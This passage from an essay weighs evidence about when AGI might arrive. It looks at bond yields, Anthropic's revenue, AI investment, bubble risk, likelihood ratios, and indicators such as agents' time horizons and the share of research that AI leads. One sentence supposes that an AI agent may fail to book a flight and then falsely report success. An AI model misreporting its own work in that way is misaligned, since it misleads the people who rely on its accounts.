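These falls in yields are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument leads us to expect. Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from the website Metaculus to check whether investors had found the new models disappointing. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

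In a simple version of the theory, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty such cuts would total about 1.5 points, most of a normal growth rate, so the simple version is probably missing something. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises one possible explanation from Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, everyone else may become keener to hold safe savings, and low rates would then not be evidence against AGI.

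Other results make it unlikely that AI news explains the rise in yields. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated the natural real interest rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in three-day windows around AI releases, although many estimates of the rate rose by about a percentage point over the same years. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of that rise, leaving most of it unexplained. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, so the two effects may partly cancel.

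### Can investors who expect AGI move the market?

Bond prices reflect beliefs about AGI only if enough investors hold those beliefs and act on them. An ordinary household that expects a windfall in 2031 can't borrow much against it, because banks lend on the basis of present income. Chow and colleagues reply that, in a standard model, limits on borrowing lower interest rates, but rates still respond just as strongly to expected growth. They also argue that professional investors could price in AGI even if most households ignored it.

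A professional investor can bet against long-term bonds. If the ten-year real yield rose from 2.9% to 6%, a ten-year bond that pays everything at maturity would lose about 27% of its value. But she profits before AGI arrives only if other investors change their minds by then, and she might have to explain losses to her clients for years. Her winnings will matter less to her if AI makes everyone rich, and they will be worthless if it kills everyone. Buying shares in AI companies is a more obvious bet.

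Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth could raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a greater risk of extinction would also lower share prices. A high share price may also reflect confidence in one company, so it isn't a reliable measure of when investors expect AGI.

### How much revenue would AGI bring in?

Customers pay for what AI can do now, so revenue depends less on beliefs about the future than share prices do. The AI Futures Project uses it as one of three ways to forecast an Automated Coder. It compares the leading AI developer's yearly revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points:

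future revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI ÷ 15)

The project estimated in August that the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Their central estimate is that growth will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

Anthropic's growth has already slowed to about that pace. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). That was about 12 times the figure for a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026), but four more quarters of 45% growth would multiply revenue by only 4.4. At the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81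 billion, up $10 billion in a month (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). A year of growth at October's pace would multiply revenue by nearly five. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

No one knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, but wages allow a rough estimate. In a $30 trillion economy like that of the United States, workers earn about $17 trillion a year, perhaps $10 trillion of it for cognitive work. If AGI did 60% of the cognitive work, it would replace $6 trillion in wages. AI revenue would be $600 billion a year if customers paid a tenth of those wages for it, and $3 trillion if they paid half. The table shows when a single company starting from $81 billion would reach each figure.

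| Yearly revenue | Growing tenfold a year | Fivefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | September 2027 | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| $3 trillion | May 2028 | early 2029 | early 2032 |

A company could earn this much without AGI, for instance by selling a tool that makes office workers worldwide somewhat faster. AGI could also bring in less. If competition pushed its price down to a hundredth of the old wages, the same $6 trillion of work would bring in only $60 billion, less than Anthropic earns now. The link between revenue and the ECI is also uncertain, because both have risen steeply over the same few years, and so have the number of chips available to serve customers and the number of people who have heard of AI.

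Revenue is better evidence about productivity. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will add about $200 billion a year to US output by the end of its ten-year period. If Anthropic's customers gain one dollar, after paying for the AI, for every dollar they spend, their gains already equal 40% of that amount. Many of these customers are abroad, and some may be experimenting with tools they will later drop. Even so, Acemoglu's figure seems unlikely to hold if several AI companies keep growing at close to this pace.

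### What AI investment reveals about beliefs

Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to Wang and Chen. Sarma and colleagues consider such spending useful evidence for forecasters because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Andrews and Farboodi cite a structural model by Wachter and Wachter in which spending by the big technology companies implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty.

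But a company can rationally spend heavily on AI even if it thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose a search company could lose a business worth $1 trillion if AI turns out to be very important and it has not invested. Spending $100 billion to protect that business is worthwhile if the chance of otherwise losing it is more than 10%. A rival with a much better search assistant could do the same damage without AGI. If every large company reasons this way, their combined spending will look like great confidence, though each may only be afraid of falling behind.

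The companies that invest most heavily also tend to make the boldest forecasts, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence. Anthropic, which has forecast powerful AI by early 2027, has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). Belief in near-term AGI could explain both the spending and the forecast, but a company that needs to raise money on this scale also has a reason to encourage that belief.

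Anthropic's commitments could pay off without AGI. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. That is only a third more than its present revenue, though it also has other costs. Goldman's forecast that the whole industry will double in five years implies growth of about 16% a year, which is also modest compared with the AGI growth models.

Investment directly makes AGI more likely to arrive soon, whatever the investors believe, because it buys the chips that AI companies use for training and research.

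### Would a bubble mean that AGI is far away?

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future profits can justify, often because they hope to sell it for even more. Wang and Chen judged in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They were most concerned about speculative data centres, highly valued private AI developers and app makers with thin profits.

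The case for a bubble begins with how much the investments need to earn. If this year's $765 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it must bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs. If companies keep investing at that rate, they will soon have five years' worth of equipment in use and need about $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue is less than a tenth of that, and in the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, although it told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Companies are also borrowing more to build, which would make a downturn worse.

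However, some companies are already making large sales. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had $81.6 billion in revenue in a single quarter, mostly from data centres, but its sales are largely other companies' AI investment and would fall with it. The growth in what Anthropic's customers pay is more persuasive. AI companies could also earn the $1 trillion without AGI. If AI made American cognitive workers 20% more productive, the gain would be worth about $2 trillion a year, and employers could pay half of it to AI companies and still benefit. Technology companies can also use some of the equipment for their existing businesses, such as advertising.

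A crash would therefore show that investors had expected too much profit too soon, which is a different mistake from expecting AGI too soon. Many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than investors paid, yet the internet became central to the economy. AGI could also cause a crash. Suppose investors value an AI company on the assumption that it will earn $100 billion a year, but several companies build AGI at about the same time and competition on price cuts its profit to $20 billion. Its shares might lose most of their value even though the forecast of AGI was correct.

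A crash could still delay AGI by cutting off the money for new chips. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs. If companies stopped adding chips and only that third disappeared, three years of progress would take four and a half years. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need more chips to test their ideas. But existing data centres would keep running, and a company with plenty of cash could buy chips cheaply from those that had failed.

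## What evidence would separate near AGI from distant AGI?

AI companies could keep raising their revenue and spending quickly whether AGI is three years away or thirty, so neither figure does much to separate the two. Useful evidence is something people would expect to see if AGI were near and would be surprised to see otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures how useful an observation is:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if AGI is near ÷ probability of the observation if it is not

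Multiplying a person's old odds by this ratio gives her new odds. A 30% probability equals odds of 3 to 7, so a ratio of 4 changes the odds to 12 to 7, or about 63%.

The table gives two examples, using invented probabilities, for someone who starts out believing there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. In the first, productivity growth stays modest through 2028. In the second, an AI learns an office job over six months as well as a new employee would.

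| | Modest productivity growth | AI that learns an office job |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if AGI arrives by 2030 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability otherwise | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.82 | 4 |
| Her belief if it happens | 26% | 63% |
| Her belief if it doesn't happen | 46% | 17% |

Modest growth barely changes her confidence in near AGI, because she would expect it whether AGI is near or distant. As the last row shows, if seeing an AI learn a job would make her more confident, she must become less confident if 2028 ends without that happening.

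Dividing the future into "AGI by 2030" and "otherwise" is crude, since "otherwise" includes AGI in 2032. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI by 2030, 30% to AGI between 2031 and 2045, and 40% to later or never. If an observation has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in those three cases, seeing it changes her beliefs to 49%, 41% and 11%. The observation is strong evidence against distant AGI but barely helps her distinguish between the first two cases. Many AI indicators are probably like this.

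### What both sides expect before AGI

Some of the best-known forecasters on each side have identified observations that would do little to settle their disagreement. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to take several decades. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. They set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

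The statement concerns "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, only faster and more cheaply, a higher bar than AGI as defined here. Until strong AGI arrives, both groups expect AI to be a fairly normal technology. They expect firms to hand over tasks gradually, people to move to other tasks, and the parts of AI research that AI can't do to limit the pace of the rest. Both groups think AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris and then falsely reported success.

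Perfect benchmark scores and botched bookings by AI agents have likelihood ratios close to one, so they do little to separate near AGI from distant AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept perfect scores without changing their view, because they doubt that such tests measure what jobs require, and AI 2027 is compatible with a botched booking.

Forecasters can agree on the most likely outcome and still give it very different probabilities. The AI 2027 team, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the team agreed "only barely". Suppose the team gave its arrival by then a 40% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 2%. Its arrival would favour the team's forecast by 20 to 1, while its absence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's by only 1.6 to 1.

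The two camps no longer agree on timing. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed its development. The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis already counts against that prediction, at least for mathematics. Because one camp now expects extraordinary events in 2027, that year should provide better evidence for choosing between the two views than either camp could have hoped for in 2025.

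### "Productivity is flat, so AGI is far off"

US output per hour is growing at close to its long-run rate, so "flat" here means no boom. The best argument for treating this as evidence against near AGI is that output per hour should pick up before AGI arrives, at least in industries that do nearly all their work on computers. If AGI arrives in 2030, the AI of 2028 should already be able to do a large share of office work, and many people could use it without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

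Sceptics also object to how believers in near-term AGI explain the missing boom. Believers can blame slow adoption, hidden investment, bottlenecks or faulty statistics, or say that the gains will come in one sudden jump. Each explanation may be reasonable, but if no economic result could count as evidence against near-term AGI, a boom couldn't count as evidence for it either.

Modest growth is only weak evidence against near AGI because most people who expect AGI soon also expect modest growth until it is close. Even a real rise in growth of one percentage point would take about nine years to detect in the national figures. Further years of modest growth add little evidence, because whatever holds growth down in one year, such as slow adoption, usually holds it down in the next, with or without AGI on the way. If each year were instead independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.82,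 four years would lower a 30% probability of near AGI to 16%.

People who expect AGI soon can answer the charge that their forecasts are unfalsifiable by naming the results that would count against them. These results don't have to be economic. For example, evidence about coding was the main reason the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast dates in 2025 and brought them forward in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

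Economic results should count as evidence too, but mainly once AGI exists. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's defense of AI 2027, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Anyone who accepts its argument should expect output per hour to rise steeply within a few years of AGI. If a company announced AGI in 2028 and output per hour was still growing by 2% a year in 2035, either the AI wasn't AGI or the argument was wrong. Someone who expects AGI soon but slow adoption isn't predicting that rise, and needs to offer a test of AI's capabilities instead.

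Sceptics can make their view unfalsifiable just as easily, by dismissing every high score as a flaw in the test and every automated task as one that never mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by naming two developments that would count against their view. They accept that it will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The second test is more useful because recursive self-improvement could happen before strong AGI is deployed.

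### "Productivity is rising, so AGI is near"

A rise in productivity would be the most persuasive evidence for near AGI if it appeared in the industries that use AI most, grew with each generation of models and did not come from extra capital or a change in the mix of workers. That pattern would suggest that AI was taking over more work each year and that firms could adopt AI quickly. It would undermine the main reason for expecting change to take decades.

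A useful technology can raise productivity without leading to AGI. Computers did so in the late 1990s, and Goldman Sachs forecasts a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year from AI that falls well short of AGI. In the illustration above, faster growth had a probability of 0.3 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.15 otherwise, so seeing it raised a 30% belief in AGI by 2030 to 46%. Someone who thinks ordinary AI could easily cause a boom might raise the 0.15 to 0.25. Faster growth would then raise her belief only to 34%, and modest growth would lower it only to 29%. The more useful she thinks today's AI is, the less she can learn about AGI from productivity.

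A rise of ten percentage points would be different, because nothing in modern American history resembles it. But AI would probably have been doing much of the economy's work for a while before such a rise appeared.

### Eight indicators

Better indicators measure what an AI needs to replace a worker rather than help one. OpenAI began publishing one in 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well coding agents handle research tasks assigned by the company's staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

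The table compares this indicator with seven others. The predictions are rough and cover the period to the end of 2028, and neither camp has endorsed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is hard to find. An undecided reader doesn't need one, because she can give each view a probability and see which column fits events better.

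| Indicator | If AGI is near | If AGI is distant | Latest reading | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks finished without help | Agents finish most tasks that take a person several days | Success on long tasks levels off | 35% of tasks of 4–8 hours at OpenAI | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |
| Work without clear feedback | AI matches experts at choosing and judging research | AI improves but experts still reject most of its work | METR rates the best AI-designed tests as borderline | Experts may disagree about quality |
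| Learning on the job | AI improves over months in one job, as a new employee does | AI needs retraining or detailed notes for each job | No widely accepted measure | Developers may update the model during the test |
| Randomised uplift studies | AI more than halves the time for ordinary work | Savings stay below about a third | 4% and 18% less time, neither clearly different from zero | Keen users refuse to work without AI |
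| Whole paid jobs without review | Customers stop checking most AI work | People still check nearly all of it | Clients would accept 41% of AI's freelance projects | The test leaves out contact with clients |
| Output per hour in the most exposed industries | Growth speeds up across several industries that use AI | Gains stay mostly in the technology sector | Up 13.7% in a year in the information sector | The figure includes making and selling AI |
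| Research progress at fixed computing power | Each gain in efficiency comes sooner than the last | Progress slows without more chips | Unknown | Companies keep adding chips |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Well over half, including choosing directions | The share stalls once AI has taken over routine work | 26% at Anthropic in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |

OpenAI's figures can support either near or distant AGI, depending on which success rate matters. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them suggests that the length of task agents finish half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's own tests. But the length they finish 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough extrapolations from two ranges of task length, but the 80%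 figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam cites as evidence that real work lags far behind the forecasts. Agents seem to be succeeding at much longer tasks while becoming only slightly more reliable on short ones. If AGI is near, the 80% figure should soon start to catch up with the 50% figure.

The average also depends on which tasks staff give to agents. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. With equal numbers of the two tasks, the average would be 52%, and with four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the same AI would average 68%. A fair test would keep the mix of tasks fixed.

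Tasks without clear feedback offer some of the best evidence, because both camps agree that AI is improving quickly where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Benjamin Todd, who expects rapid progress, would not be surprised either. Todd (2026), *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. The rate of improvement on these tasks therefore separates the two views better than current performance does.

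Todd's examples include a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 could complete none of them in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November. He also cites a test in which models and experts rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models' ratings will be as good as the experts' in the first half of 2028. This prediction is clear enough that a miss should count against him.

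But such tests need a way to be graded, so Todd's evidence leaves out the work that is hardest to judge. Companies can also train models on anything that someone can grade. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one test that companies had not focused on in training, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Tests that developers haven't seen or trained for would better show whether skills carry over to new kinds of work.

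Learning on the job matters because it would remove the need to prepare AI separately for each employer. A researcher could place an AI in a real accounts department for six months and compare its mistakes in the first and last months with those of a new employee. She would have to stop the developer from updating the model and decide how much written guidance to allow. An AI that improves by keeping good notes may be as useful as one that has truly learned, but if a person has to write the notes, the employer is still doing much of the preparation.

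An AI that can finish a job may still not be safe to leave unsupervised. In Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made only two errors, but one required a person to step in. If an employer can't predict which jobs will need help, someone has to watch all of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. The time people spend supervising each hour's worth of AI work should stay high if they are right, and fall steeply if AGI is near.

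To test whether AI can drive its own improvement without more chips, a company could set aside a fixed number of chips, let AI do as much of the research on them as it can, and record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. The published evidence can't answer this question because METR measured total progress at Anthropic while the company was adding chips.

METR's finding also shows that a result can surprise every forecaster and still favour one forecast over another. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration at just under 4%. If a model with much later dates put it at 1%, the finding would favour Kokotajlo's model by almost 4 to 1.

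### RAND's triggers for revising long timelines

Sarma and colleagues at RAND say that planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The first trigger doesn't specify how often AI has to succeed. On METR's tests, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would finish a two-week, 80-hour project about 28% of the time. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model will reach a 50% success rate on such projects around May 2027 and 80% in early 2028. Someone who needs only one impressive example might say AI has already met the trigger.

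AI may reach the second trigger sooner. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August, and at that pace it would pass half in February 2027. But leading work under supervision may not amount to substantially automating it, and Anthropic is only one company.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. Crossing a threshold shouldn't change beliefs much either, because most of the evidence arrives while the indicator is climbing. If the threshold is 50%, someone who has followed the indicator should believe almost the same thing at 51% as they did at 49%.

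Each kind of evidence addresses a particular disagreement. Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems bear on whether today's methods are enough for AGI, automated research bears on how fast AI could improve itself, and productivity bears on how quickly AI spreads. Keeping these separate helps avoid the common mistake of treating slow adoption as proof that AI lacks an ability.

In their ratings of the evidence for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call capital investment a highly robust signal and forecasts of economic impact a weak one. These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts the date of AGI. Companies report their investment fairly accurately, but they might invest as much even if AGI were not near, so a robust signal can still have a likelihood ratio near one.

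### Registering a test in advance

Forecasters on both sides can avoid later disputes by agreeing beforehand on what counts as evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments with standard questions that resolve within six to 24 months. In an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin, and they still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Such a record shows whose short-term forecasts deserve trust, though it may not apply to a question as large as AGI.

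A good forecasting question includes a measure, a threshold, a deadline and a judge. Suppose a research group puts AI systems into 50 bookkeeping jobs for six months, with nobody checking their routine entries. Independent auditors then compare the books with those of 50 newly hired bookkeepers, without knowing which are which. Forecasters estimate the probability that the AI systems will make at most as many serious errors as the people in a trial that ends by December 2028. If someone who expects AGI by 2030 says 60% and someone who doesn't says 15%, a success will favour the first view by 4 to 1 and a failure will favour the second by about 2 to 1. If they give nearly the same probability, the result will be only weak evidence for either view, though it may still be useful to employers.

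Outsiders should judge whether AI companies have met their goals for automating research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November figures show agents finishing only about a third of four- to eight-hour tasks without help. This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern may get help, but OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and declared success. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders could agree now on what that system would have to do without help.

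Forecasters who use several indicators should also say in advance how much weight each will get. In its February 2026 scorecard, the AI Futures Project listed where several measures would stand at the end of the year if events kept pace with AI 2027. The leading company would have yearly revenue of $55 billion, and AI would complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks 80% of the time. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached $81 billion by the end of October. But the best public models' 80% time horizon is about five hours, roughly 16 months behind that mark at the present rate of doubling. Someone who picked one of these measures today could argue either that AI 2027 was too cautious or that it was far too bold.

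Adding more indicators provides little extra evidence if they measure the same thing. Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a 30% belief to 99%. But time horizons, uplift and the share of research that AI leads all depend heavily on coding skill. If they rise together for that reason, they may count for little more than a single observation, which would raise the belief to 63%.

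Writing down a dated forecast can help the forecaster spot errors before the deadline. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, with ten months of the year left, she wrote that those about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

Every question about the next two years also needs a rule for deliberate slowdowns, such as a government halting large training runs. The forecasters could cancel the question if a halt lasts more than, say, three months, or extend the deadline by the length of the halt. They have to choose the rule before they know whose forecast it will favor.
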